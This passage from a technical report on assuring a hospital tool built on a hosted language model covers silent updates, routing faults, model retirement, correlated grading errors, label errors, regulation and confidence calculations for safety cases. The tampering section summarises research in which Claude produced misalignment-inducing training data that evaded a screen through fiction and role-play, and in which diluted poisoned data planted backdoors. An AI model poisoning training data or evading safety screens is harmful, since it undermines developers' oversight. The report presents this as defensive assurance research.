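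Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, call a claim "bound" if its identifier refers to the same configuration throughout the period and setting in which people will use the claim, and "unbound" otherwise. An unbound claim may be true of the tested system, but a later reader cannot tell whether that system is the one now in service. Whether a claim is bound depends on its scope, because "version 4" might refer to one configuration for a week in one region, but to several over a year across all of the supplier's data centres.

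Besides a version number, the hospital should therefore store with each result the date, the exact model identifier, the settings, its own instructions to the model, and the company and interface through which it reached the model. These records let a reviewer see which parts of a result are out of date, though they won't stop the supplier from making changes.

### Changes without notice

A silent update, as Abraham and Bucknall define it in *Silent Updates* (2026), is a change that materially affects a system's behaviour without public disclosure. A supplier can retrain the model or compress it to save computing power. It can also change the hidden instructions, safety filters or rules for routing requests without changing the model, and these changes get less attention in most regulation.

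A study of nine companies that sell access to their own models found that seven publish numerical safety results, but none gives outsiders enough information to confirm that the model in service is the one in the published evaluation. All nine offer dated or numbered identifiers, five document a way to fix requests to one snapshot, and two publish a list of which snapshot each general name points to. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has kept the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 while moving it through several versions of the model. One person did the scoring and a co-author audited it. They used only public documents and ordinary access, so a hospital with a contract might learn more.

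Even a dated snapshot may change. OpenAI attaches a code to its responses that is meant to identify the configuration that produced them. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 observations of this code for six model names over two months and found that none of the names, including the dated ones, led to a stable configuration. A new code may reflect only a server upgrade that does not change the answers, but the customer cannot tell.

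Some changes to a hosted model alter its answers. In April 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4o became noticeably more flattering after a training update, and the company reversed the change within four days. The model's name stayed the same throughout, so researchers who had tested it a week earlier could not know whether their results still held. Smaller changes are harder to confirm. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a manual check in which a database function from Anthropic's Sonnet 4 model passed every test one day and failed one the next. The model may have changed silently, but language models can give different answers to the same request, and one function is too little evidence to rule out chance.

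Customers can look for changes themselves. Some services return log probabilities, which measure how likely the model was to produce each possible next piece of text. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) shows that customers can use these numbers to detect a single step of extra training. However, only 23% of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a gateway to several hundred models, returned them on request. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) addresses the harder case, in which the customer sees only the model's answers and has to balance false alarms, missed changes and the cost of constant checking. These methods can detect a change, but the hospital has to repeat its ranking tests to find out whether the change made the ranking worse.

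Proving that nothing has changed would require the supplier's help. Ristea and Mavroudis propose cryptographic attestation, in which the supplier's infrastructure produces evidence of which configuration handled a request. Outside checks do not need the supplier's cooperation, but a supplier that knew the test questions in advance could tune a new version to answer them as the old one did.

The hospital should also read the terms of service before it plans any tests. Six of the nine companies that Abraham and Bucknall studied restrict benchmarking or competitive use in ways that may discourage outside evaluation. If the evidence plan relies on monthly tests, the contract needs to permit them and let the hospital show the results to an assessor.

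### Faults the supplier has not noticed

The hospital's case assumes that the model supplier announces every version change. Even if the supplier does, the hospital may not be protected, because answers can get worse without a version change and without the supplier knowing.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a routing error in August and September 2025 that sent some requests for Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. The error affected 0.8% of requests at first, but after a routine change to the way Anthropic spread its traffic, the share reached 16% in the worst hour. The error was much rarer on other platforms, peaking at 0.18% of requests on Amazon's Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. If a customer had tested the model through Google and then bought it directly from Anthropic, the test results would not have been good evidence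 about the service they bought.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because the model often recovered from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations users were complaining about. Routing was "sticky", so a user whose request went to the wrong server would probably get the same server for follow-up requests. The calculation for clean tests assumes that results are independent, and sticky routing can make that assumption false. If the hospital sends 300 letters in one afternoon, they may all reach servers that work correctly, so it would do better to spread them over several weeks.

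Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its coding product in spring 2026 to a lower default for how long the model reasons, a bug that discarded earlier reasoning, and an instruction to keep answers short. Customers who used the models directly through the developer interface were unaffected. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm from the instruction, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction.

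The hospital could ask for a wider clause that requires the supplier to announce changes to settings, filters and routing as well as versions. This would be worth having, but the supplier still could not announce bugs it had not found.

### A dispute about the access route

An election study in autumn 2026 shows how an unrecorded route can leave a result open to dispute. In *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026), the US nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good reports on a test of seven AI platforms that it commissioned before the midterms. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline or skip a required step. One in three of Claude's answers about how to vote was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one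 in ten for ChatGPT.

NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (November 2026) reported Anthropic's reply that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the company's developer interface. The nonprofit that ran the test answered that it had obtained comparable results on the web interface. Its October announcement gives error rates by platform but does not mention which interface was used. To settle the matter, someone would have to put the same questions through both interfaces on the same days and publish the paired answers.

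Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* describes an earlier test after which two companies also gave this explanation, pointing to the use of developer interfaces. Anthropic had said then that its election safeguards would reach its own chatbot first. So whatever one makes of the 2026 dispute, suppliers sometimes give their own products protections that customers of the developer interface lack. The hospital's tool uses such an interface, so a doctor who pastes a few letters into the supplier's public chatbot and likes the answers learns little about the tool.

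### Retirement

Suppliers also withdraw models altogether. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (Ku and Siddiqui, 2026) covers 22 retired models from three providers. The median time from release to retirement was 16.45 months, and the range was about four to 40 months. The retirement date can depend on which service hosts the model. Anthropic withdrew Claude Sonnet 3.7 from its own services in February 2026, but Google Cloud set a later date.

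After the model is retired, the hospital still has its records but can no longer query the model. Suppose a patient complains two years later that the tool ranked their letter too low. The hospital can show the letter, the score and the instructions, but it can't test whether a clearer sentence would have changed the score. The only safe course is to run such tests while the model is still available.

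A recommended replacement may behave quite differently from the original model. Groq, which hosts other developers' models, advised customers using Llama 3.3 70B to switch to GPT-OSS 120B. Ku and Siddiqui compared the two on 50 approve-or-decline cases and found that the replacement reversed 19 decisions, 18 of them from approve to decline. Random variation is an unlikely explanation, since repeated runs of the same model rarely disagreed. But they made the comparison after the fact from existing outputs, with different settings for the two models, so the result is a reason to test replacements but doesn't show how often they disagree with the originals in general.

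### When another company's model marks the answers

The hospital tested how well the hosted model finds medicine names in 400 letters, and had a second language model mark the results. The two models may make the same mistakes even if they come from different companies, and researchers have measured how often models share mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. They counted only the questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because two accurate models agree on most questions by being right. In one collection of multiple-choice results, pairs of models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, where chance would give 33%. In a larger collection, the figures were 42% and 13%. Errors were more alike when models came from the same company or shared a basic design, but accurate models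 also made similar errors even when their companies and designs differed. A hospital that buys the two best models on the market may therefore find that their errors overlap more than it expects.

They also used models to grade answers. Each model overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. It underrated more accurate models.

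The total score can hide this. Suppose the hosted model makes a mistake in 40 of the 400 letters. The marking model makes the same mistake in 12 of those and passes them, and it wrongly fails 10 letters that the hosted model got right. It therefore reports 38 errors, 28 real and 10 false, which gives a measured accuracy of 90.5% when the true accuracy is 90%. The score is nearly right, but 12 letters with missed or misread medicines were marked correct, and they share some feature that both models handle badly.

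The pharmacists can find this out without marking everything by hand. If they check a random 100 of the 362 letters that the marking model passed, they have about a 98% chance of finding at least one of the 12. They would learn less by rechecking the letters it failed, though a busy team would naturally look there.

These correlations come mostly from multiple-choice tests on models available in 2025, and the rate for drug names in referral letters could be higher or lower. The problem also occurs outside language models. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* compares a benchmark's check for failure with a monitor on 456 customer-service runs. Both methods flagged 161 of the runs, compared with about 93 expected if they were independent. The paper attributes the overlap to shared labels and counts sources that share labels as a single source of evidence.

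### How AMLAS argues about data

AMLAS is a method for building safety cases for machine-learning components. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York published it in 2021 as *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*. Under AMLAS, data needs its own requirements, as software does.

The developer first derives safety requirements for the component, then determines what data a model needs to meet them. These data requirements cover four properties. In the data argument, the developer justifies the data requirements as sufficient and either shows that the actual datasets meet them or explains why a shortfall is acceptable.

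| Property | Question | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Do the examples come from the setting in which the system will work? | Letters from family doctors, not from one hospital department to another |
| Completeness | Do they cover the full range of situations? | Winter respiratory letters, rare cancers, letters with the urgent sentence at the end |
| Accuracy | Are the measurements and labels right? | A specialist today would give the same urgency grade |
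| Balance | Are there enough examples of each important kind? | Enough urgent letters to measure misses, even if urgent letters are rare in practice |

Balance and relevance can conflict. A test set in which half the letters are urgent is good for measuring how often urgent letters are missed, but it is misleading about how many routine letters will end up at the top of the queue.

AMLAS also separates the data by purpose. Developers train the model on one set and check their progress on another. A third set, which they do not see, is for verification. A log records how people gathered and processed the data and why. The log brings provenance into the argument because an assessor can use it to ask who wrote the letters, who graded them and what was removed.

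The method was designed for teams that train their own models, so a buyer has to adapt it. The hospital cannot apply it to the hosted model's training data, which it has never seen. It can apply the method to the licensed test set, but because that dataset already exists, the hospital will be tempted to write requirements that describe whatever it bought. It should write them before anyone opens the file. Two consultants compared the dataset's letters with the hospital's own, which provides evidence of the dataset's relevance but not of its accuracy, which the hospital has so far assumed.

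### Wrong labels and familiar questions

Label errors are common even in widely used test sets. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, examined ten such sets and estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong.

A much lower rate of wrong grades can still badly distort a result when the important cases are rare. Suppose the licensed dataset has 1,000 letters, of which the specialists graded 100 urgent and 900 routine. The tool ranks 96 of the urgent letters high enough, so the hospital reports 96%. Now suppose that ten of the "routine" letters were really urgent and the tool ranked them low. The test counted these as successes, but the tool actually caught 96 of 110 urgent letters, or 87%. With only ten wrong grades in 1,000, the true miss rate is 13%, more than three times the reported 4%.

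Having specialists regrade 200 letters, as suggested earlier, helps less here than it seems to. If they regraded 200 of the 900 routine letters and found no mistakes, there could still be as many as 11 urgent letters among the 900, at the usual 95% confidence. For this claim, the hospital may have to regrade all 900.

A test also loses its value if the model was trained on the answers. The licensor may have sold the same letters and grades to the company that trained the hosted model, in which case good agreement with the grades could partly reflect memorization. The hospital can't inspect the training data, but it can check whether accuracy drops on newly graded letters written after version 4 was released. Similar accuracy would make overlap less of a concern, but a drop would not prove it, since newer letters may differ in other ways.

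Staff can also create overlap themselves. If they read the tool's mistakes on the test letters, improve their instructions to the model and test again on the same letters, the second score will be too high because they have used the verification set as development data.

### Tampering, and why a clean screen is not enough

Someone could also alter the dataset deliberately. Removing the letters that are hardest for models, for instance, could make a poor tool look good. The hospital can use a hash, a digital fingerprint of the file, to confirm that its copy matches the licensor's, but this would not detect tampering that happened before the licensor calculated the hash.

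Tampering with training data is more dangerous, and its effects could reach the hospital through the hosted model. Suppliers screen training data for harmful content, and a buyer may read "all training data passed safety screening" in a supplier's safety case. That statement supports the claim that the screen found nothing, which is weaker than the claim that the data are harmless.

One reason is that an attacker can keep trying. If a screen stops 99% of harmful submissions and the attempts are independent, someone who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of getting at least one through. Balcells Obeso and colleagues tested this at Anthropic in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026). They told Claude to write data that would make a small research model misaligned, and let Claude practise against a screen. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly with fiction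 and role-play.

The other reason is that data act on a model in combination, while a screen usually judges items separately. Clarke and colleagues (November 2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, found that poisoned data with little effect alone could create a backdoor once someone added clean, contrasting data. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. So an assessor who separately approved two harmless-looking datasets would have no evidence about a model trained on both.

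Both results concern small models, and neither shows that anyone has poisoned a commercial one, but they limit what a screening report can support. Testing the finished model gives better evidence of its ordinary behaviour, although the tests may never include the trigger. Records of who could add to the data, and when, address a risk that neither screening nor model testing covers well.

### What the EU AI Act requires of suppliers

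The EU AI Act gives some buyers a right to part of this information. It has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as large language models, and for high-risk systems, which include some systems used in health care, employment and policing. A hospital that builds a high-risk tool and puts it into service under its own name is the "provider" and has the main duties.

| Who | Duty | Applies from |
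|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model (Article 53) | Give companies that build on the model documentation of its capabilities and limits | 2 August 2025 |
| Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk (Article 55) | Also evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and attack | 2 August 2025 |
| Supplier of a component for a high-risk system (Article 25) | Agree in writing what information, technical access and help the system's provider will get | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
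| Provider of a high-risk system (Articles 10 and 18) | Use relevant, representative data that are as free of errors as possible, and keep technical documentation for ten years | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

The later dates come from an amendment called the Digital Omnibus (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The first date applies to uses that the Act lists directly, and the second to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Emergency patient triage is on the list, but ranking outpatient letters is not obviously emergency triage. If the hospital's tool is high-risk, it is probably because it counts as a medical device that needs independent assessment, in which case the 2028 date would apply.

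For now, the hospital can rely on Article 53 but not on Article 25. Article 53 documentation must cover details such as the model's intended tasks, its input and output formats, and the type and origin of its training data. The Act does not require it to include error rates for any particular use, so a supplier could comply fully without providing evidence for the ranking claim. Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence need not provide this documentation unless the model poses systemic risk.

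Article 25 is closer to what an assurance case requires, because it mentions technical access and assistance. However, it protects trade secrets and leaves the two parties to negotiate the details. It also exempts free and open-source components other than general-purpose models. A hospital signing a three-year contract now should ask for these terms, since the duty could begin before the contract ends.

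The Act does little about silent change. Abraham and Bucknall note that governance frameworks often refer to "material" or "substantial" changes without clearly defining when one requires disclosure or a new evaluation. As Ku and Siddiqui point out, a provider must keep technical documentation for ten years and the logs under its control for at least six months, but those rules do not require the original model to remain usable.

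### Third-party models in medical devices

Medical-device regulators generally hold manufacturers responsible for the software they buy. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes this position in *Off-The-Shelf Software Use in Medical Devices* (2023). The FDA asks the manufacturer to identify the version, explain why the software suits the device, and analyse what would happen if the software failed. These basic requests resemble those of IEC 62304.

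Where a failure could cause serious harm, the manufacturer should also show, under the guidance, that the software's developer used suitable methods, preferably through an audit. The manufacturer should also show that it can maintain the device itself if the developer ends support. If an audit is impossible and a serious risk remains, the software may be unsuitable for that device. Few customers of a hosted language model could audit its developer, and because these models have a typical life of 16 months, support will almost certainly end.

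That guidance was written with conventional software in mind. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software asks manufacturers to describe their training and test data, explain who decided the correct answers, and show that the two datasets are independent. A manufacturer that trained its own model can provide all of this, but one that builds on a third party's language model can usually provide information only about its test data. In a November 2024 discussion paper for an advisory committee, the FDA acknowledged that device makers may have limited information about, and control over, a third party's foundation model, but it did not set a rule for such cases.

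Manufacturers can also ask the FDA to approve a plan for future changes. The plan has to specify the changes and how the manufacturer will test each one. This suits a company that schedules its own updates, but the plan can't easily cover a supplier's unannounced updates, because the manufacturer can't describe them beforehand or choose when they happen.

### The hospital's evidence, item by item

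After three months of requests and tests, the hospital sorts what it has into evidence obtained, evidence refused and evidence that nobody could supply.

| Dependency | Obtained | Refused | Impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Tests on the hospital's own letters, spread over six weeks; the supplier's count of 16 misses in 800 | A list of training data; notice of changes to filters and routing | Results for a version that does not exist yet |
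| Licensed dataset | The whole file and its hash; a comparison with local letters; 200 routine letters regraded | The names of other customers who bought the letters | The original specialists' rate of agreement, because the licensor kept only one final grade per letter |
| Drug-interaction lookup | The operator's safety case; 299 known drug pairs with no misses; a check of fifty pairs every morning | A dated copy of the database | A list that includes interactions nobody has discovered |

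Some refusals matter less than they appear to. The hospital wanted the licensor's customer list to find out whether the model supplier had trained on the test letters. It tested the tool on new letters instead, and accuracy was about the same. The operator of the lookup will not release its database. The morning check would catch a large fault within a day, but it could easily miss the loss of a single interaction that isn't among the fifty pairs.

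The supplier refuses to announce changes to filters and routing, and the hospital has no good substitute for those announcements. It can send the same letters every day and compare the scores, which would reveal a broad change, but this test would probably miss a fault like the one that affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests.

Where the hospital cannot obtain evidence, it needs to make narrower claims. The model claim is already limited to version 4, and the hospital can limit the medicines claim to interactions on the published list. It cannot recover the original specialists' rate of agreement, but it can measure how often its own three specialists agree and use that rate to judge how far to trust any urgency grade.

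The evidence that the hospital did obtain revealed the most serious problem. Specialists regraded 200 letters and considered two urgent, both of which the tool had ranked low. At that rate, about nine of the 900 letters would be urgent but ranked low, though a sample of this size is consistent with anything from two to about thirty. The hospital had been recording those letters as successes. Until its specialists finish reading the remaining 700, it has to note that the reported accuracy of 96% is probably too high.

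## Tracing how far an open item weakens a claim

The wrong grades in the licensed dataset cast doubt on the hospital's accuracy figure. The safety committee needs to know which claims this affects, and how badly. The author can use logic to find the affected claims, following the doubt upwards from claim to claim. Probabilities can sometimes help show how badly those claims are affected, but they mean little while the argument has a gap.

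### Three values for a claim

Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for writing and assessing cases, has explicit rules for tracing a doubt. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) gives each claim one of three values. A claim is "true" if the argument beneath it is complete and unchallenged, and "false" if evidence or argument contradicts it. Otherwise it is "unsupported", meaning only that the case has not settled whether it is true.

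A defeater is also a claim, so it has a value. For example, the defeater "The dataset contains urgent letters graded as routine" is unsupported when first written down, because nobody has investigated it. A defeater can target the main argument or another defeater. It can be as vague at first as "I think there's something missing here", and it need not be the exact opposite of its target.

Clarissa, the software for the method, treats every reasoning step as sound unless a defeater points at it. Reviewers can explain their objection in a defeater, which they couldn't do with a tick box. But a diagram may have no defeaters because nobody has reviewed it.

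### How a doubt moves up the argument

The rules cover everything an argument can contain.

| Item | Value |
|---|---|
| Assumption | True |
| Claim with nothing beneath it | Unsupported |
| Claim from an external subcase | Whatever value the subcase gives its top claim, or unsupported if nobody has assessed it |
| Claim about what somebody measured | True if the evidence is present, otherwise unsupported |
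| Claim about what the measurement means | True if the evidence strongly favours it, false if the evidence strongly contradicts it, otherwise unsupported |
| Claim that rests on other claims | True if all of them are true, including any side-claim, otherwise unsupported |
| Claim with an ordinary defeater against it | Unsupported if the defeater is true or unsupported; unaffected if the defeater is false |

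Under these rules, even a claim with ten good test reports beneath it becomes unsupported as soon as a reviewer attaches one unexamined question. Every claim that depends on it also becomes unsupported, up to and including the top claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applies the same rule to advanced AI systems, so the top claim has no support until the developers have dismissed every defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt.

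A false premise leaves the claim above it unsupported, but does not make the claim false. Inferring that a claim is false because a premise is false is a fallacy called "denying the antecedent", since the conclusion may hold for some other reason. Suppose the hospital argues that clinicians reach urgent letters in time because the tool puts them near the top of the queue. If the tool ranks them badly, clinicians may still reach them in time because the queue is short that month. The hospital has lost its reason to believe the claim, but has not gained a reason to disbelieve it.

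An author can assert that a claim is false by using an exact defeater, which is the claim's negation. Exactly one of the two is true, so showing that the defeater is false shows that the claim is true.

How serious an "unsupported" value is depends on how the author words the top claim. If the claim is "the tool is acceptably safe", the value means that the case needs more work. But it practically refutes the claim "this argument establishes that the tool is acceptably safe".

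GSN has an extension for recording challenges to an argument, but Bloomfield and colleagues note that it has no "unsupported" value and leaves experts to judge how far a doubt spreads. An author who uses GSN can still apply the rules by hand.

### The dataset question, claim by claim

In the hospital's argument, the ranking claim rests on the tool's 96% accuracy on the licensed dataset. That figure is relevant only if accuracy on the test referrals is a fair guide to accuracy on the hospital's own referrals, so the measurement claim appears both as a side-claim of this step and beneath the top claim. The measurement claim depends on the dataset's urgency grades being right, which the hospital originally recorded as an assumption. To keep the trace simple, we treat everything else in the case as settled.

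A committee member asks whether some of the "routine" letters are really urgent, and the author records the question as a defeater against the claim that the grades are right. Later, the specialists regrade 200 letters and find two that are urgent. The last column of the table covers the hypothetical case in which they regrade all 900, correct the file, and find that the tool's recalculated accuracy is still high enough.

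| Claim | Before the question | Question recorded | Two wrong grades found | All 900 regraded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defeater: "Some letters graded routine are urgent" | Absent | Unsupported | True | False, for the corrected file |
| The grades are right | True (assumed) | Unsupported | Unsupported | True |
| Measurement | True | Unsupported | Unsupported | True |
| Ranking | True | Unsupported | Unsupported | True |
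| Medicines, outage and review | True | True | True | True |
| Top claim | True | Unsupported | Unsupported | True |

Recording the question changed the top claim from true to unsupported, although the dataset stayed the same. The case was no stronger before the committee member spoke, because the earlier "true" depended on an assumption that nobody had checked.

Before the two urgent letters were found, somebody had to investigate. Finding them changed only the defeater's value, but the hospital then had to repair its argument and may have to repair the tool as well. A committee that sees only the top claim's value cannot tell these situations apart, so the author should report each defeater's value with it.

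The trace follows only the links that the author drew. If the author had put the measurement claim only beneath the top claim, the ranking claim would have stayed true in every column, even though its main evidence was in doubt. Doubt could also spread downwards, since a mistake near the top may mean that everything beneath it supports the wrong claim. Bloomfield and colleagues offer no rule for this, because working out which part of an argument to change takes judgement.

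Once the hospital has corrected the file, it can keep the defeater in the case as a comment, with a note explaining the error and the fix. The next reviewer will probably ask the same question and can read the answer there.

### Objections with several parts

A partial answer does not remove an objection. Bloomfield and colleagues illustrate this with an electrician who has installed a new light. The main argument is that the light works because the bulb, switch and wiring are all in order, with a side-claim that these three are enough. A reviewer objects that each part may be in order now but fail soon. If that is true of even one part, the objection stands.

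The author provides evidence that the bulb is a long-lasting LED. That makes "the bulb will soon wear out" false, but nobody has examined how long the switch and the wiring will last. The objection therefore stays unsupported, and so do the side-claim and the top claim. The reviewer's concern is fair, and the remedy is to extend the main argument to cover whether the light will keep working as well as whether it works now. Bloomfield and colleagues say that in normal practice they would have accepted the objection and revised the case at once.

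The hospital is in a similar position if somebody objects that the dataset makes the tool look too accurate, either because the model had seen the letters in training or because some grades are wrong. The hospital's test on new letters largely addresses the first concern, but the objection remains until the specialists have dealt with the grades.

Tracing by hand becomes unreliable in a large case. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (Murugesan, Wong and colleagues, 2024) describes how to translate a case into logical rules, which a program uses to show why it cannot prove a claim. The person writing the case first breaks each statement into an object, a property and an environment, which helps expose mismatches. In a small example about whether a student is a safe driver, the student's licence might come from a different state than the one where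 the trip takes place. The program could similarly flag a test of version 4 used to support a claim about version 5, but only if the writer had entered the versions. As of 2024, according to Bloomfield and colleagues, Clarissa did not yet implement the rules for false claims.

### The effect of calling something an assumption

If the author calls an open item an assumption, it counts as true and has no effect on the claims above it. Calling the same item a defeater makes the top claim unsupported. An external subcase has a safer default, since it is unsupported until somebody assesses it.

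Suppose nobody at the hospital has read the lookup operator's safety case. The medicines claim counts as unsupported if the author cites that case, but as true if the author instead writes "the lookup's answers are accurate" as an assumption, even though the hospital knows no more about the lookup. Assurance 2.0 requires a justification for every assumption, but a person has to judge whether the justification is any good. A reader therefore needs the list of assumptions as well as the value of the top claim.

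Assumptions also help explore an unfinished case. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest temporarily assuming the claim that some missing evidence is meant to support, then checking whether the argument above it works. The hospital has no results yet for "The tool ranks letters as well in winter as in summer". If it assumes this claim and the top claim becomes true, only the winter trial is missing. If the top claim stays unsupported, the case has another gap, which the hospital can look for without waiting for winter.

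Tracing how far an open item weakens a claim is a tool for building a case. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) accept that someone building a case may ignore missing parts or assume they are good, but say that missing parts would be "catastrophic" in a final evaluation.

### How much a piece of evidence adds

A supplier's report can be genuine and still add little. Whether the hospital may conclude that the model is good depends on how likely it would be to see such a report if the model were poor. One way to express this is a measure that the mathematician I. J. Good developed from wartime codebreaking:

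$$\log \frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid \text{not } C)}$$

Here E is the evidence and C is the claim. The result is zero if the evidence is equally likely whether or not the claim is true, positive if the evidence favours the claim, and negative if it counts against the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, recommend several measures of this kind and allow assessors to use the ideas informally, without calculation.

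Suppose a good model would get a favourable report 95% of the time, and a poor model 80% of the time because the supplier chooses which tests to publish. A favourable report is then only 1.19 times as likely from a good model as from a poor one, and it would raise a hospital's confidence in the model from 50% to 54%. If an outside laboratory chose the tests, a poor model might get a favourable report only 10% of the time. The ratio would then be 9.5, and the report would raise the hospital's confidence from 50% to 90%, even though it could contain the same figures as the first report.

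Confidence can be high after a test even if the test added little. In the invented software example with an unexamined test oracle, correct software passes its tests 98.53% of the time and faulty software passes 33.07% of the time, a ratio of about 3. Passing raises confidence in the software from 98.5% to 99.5%, so nearly all the confidence was there before the test. If the testers first insist on a testable specification, the ratio rises to about 7.5.

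### Choosing a formula for confidence

Two claims can both be true under the logical rules and still deserve different amounts of confidence. In their December 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby define confidence as an assessor's estimate of the probability that a claim is true, and doubt as one minus confidence. They calculate confidence upward from the evidence and assumptions at the bottom of the argument to the top claim.

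Confidence in a conclusion is simple to calculate when the step has one premise. If confidence is 80% in the premise and 90% in the side-claim, and the inference preserves 95% of the premise's confidence, confidence in the conclusion is 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.90, or 68.4%.

When an argument has several premises, the right formula depends on why it has several. The table below applies each formula to the same three confidences from the report (0.90, 0.85 and 0.80). In the formulas, c is the confidence in a premise and d is the doubt.

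| How the premises relate | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The conclusion needs all of them, and they are independent | c₁ × c₂ × c₃ | 0.612 |
| The conclusion needs all of them, and nobody knows how they depend on one another | 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + d₃), or zero if that is negative | 0.55 |
| Each builds on the ones before it | c₁ × (c₂ given c₁) × (c₃ given both) | 0.761, if the conditional values are 0.89 and 0.95 |
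| Each supports the whole conclusion in a different way, and their doubts are independent | 1 − (d₁ × d₂ × d₃) | 0.997 |
| Each supports the whole conclusion, but the weaker ones add nothing to the strongest | The highest of the three | 0.90 |
| Each covers a separate part of the problem | Weighted sum | 0.86, with weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 |

The results run from 0.55 to 0.997, so a reader who sees a confidence figure should ask which formula produced it.

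The **product of confidences** and the **sum of doubts** both suit premises that are all necessary. The product assumes the premises are independent, while the sum of doubts gives a lower limit on confidence that holds whether or not they are. Bloomfield and Rushby once used these formulas throughout an argument but now reserve them for particular steps, because the results shrink quickly as an argument grows. With twenty premises at 95% confidence each, the product is 36% and the sum-of-doubts limit is zero.

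When each premise builds on the last, multiplying the confidence figures gives an exact result if each later figure already assumes that the earlier premises hold. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* includes an argument that the developer will withdraw a dangerous AI function within a week. The developer must detect a new kind of cyberattack, revise the safety case, and then take the system offline. Confidence in the three stages is 48%, 81% and 56%, so the product is about 22%. The sum-of-doubts limit is zero, which is correct but uninformative.

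**Product of doubts.** This suits separate lines of support for the same claim. In the unreachable-code example, testing gives 95% confidence and static analysis 90%. Adding them would count twice the concerns that both methods remove. If the methods are independent, that overlap is 0.95 × 0.90, so

$$0.95 + 0.90 - 0.855 = 0.995$$

Multiplying the doubts gives the same answer, since 0.05 × 0.10 leaves a doubt of 0.005. But the step depends on a side-claim that the two methods are diverse and independent enough. If confidence in the side-claim is 90%, the combined confidence drops to about 89.5%.

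The resulting 89.5% is lower than the 95% from testing alone. Bloomfield and Rushby comment that diversity adds little when confidence in the side-claim is low, but here their formula makes the second method appear to do harm, because multiplying by confidence in the side-claim gives no credit for the case where the side-claim is false. Even if static analysis merely repeated the work of testing, the hospital would still have the 95% from testing. Including that case gives 0.90 × 0.995 + 0.10 × 0.95, or about 99%. The 89.5% is better treated as a reason to check whether the two methods are independent than as an estimate.

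Independence also matters more when the individual confidences are low. If two supports each have 49% confidence, multiplying their doubts gives a combined confidence of 74%, but the true figure could be anywhere from 49%, if they overlap completely, to 98%, if they do not overlap at all.

If an argument divides a problem into parts that do not overlap, such as different hazards, overall confidence can be calculated as a **weighted sum** of the confidence in each part, weighted by its share of the risk. Suppose 60% of the risk comes from one hazard alone, 30% from another alone, and 10% from everything else, including both hazards occurring together. If confidence in the three parts is 90%, 95% and 80%, the weighted sum is 90.5%. Multiplying this by 99% confidence that the list of parts is complete lowers it to 89.6%.

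If the dependencies are too complex for any of these formulas, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a Bayesian belief network, which is a diagram of how probabilities affect one another. Somebody has to build it by hand, because an assurance argument does not record which premises share a cause. Such a cause could be a test oracle that affects several results or a language model shared by two parts of a tool.

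### A what-if for the hospital

Under Bloomfield and Rushby's rules, the hospital's case is not ready to be scored while it has open items, so any figure for it is hypothetical. Such a figure shows how sensitive the conclusion is to each dependency, but it cannot justify putting the tool into service.

Suppose the top claim needs three things to be true, and the committee starts with 0.95 for the hosted model, 0.90 for the dataset's grades and 0.99 for the lookup. After the specialists find the two wrong grades, the committee lowers the 0.90 to 0.50.

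| | Dataset at 0.90 | Dataset at 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Product of confidences | 0.846 | 0.470 |
| Sum-of-doubts limit | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| Highest possible confidence | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Simple average, for comparison | 0.947 | 0.813 |

The third row follows because a conclusion that needs every premise cannot be more certain than its least certain premise. With the dataset at 0.50, confidence in the conclusion lies between 0.44 and 0.50 whether or not the three dependencies are independent, so the committee can see that the dataset is the problem without settling that question.

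The same calculation helps in deciding where to spend effort. Raising the hosted model from 0.95 to 0.99 would increase the product only from 0.470 to 0.490, whereas restoring the dataset to 0.90 would bring it back to 0.846. Averaging the three values would be wrong because the dependencies are not alternatives or separate shares of the risk. The average would be 0.813 even though one of the dependencies is as likely to fail as to hold.

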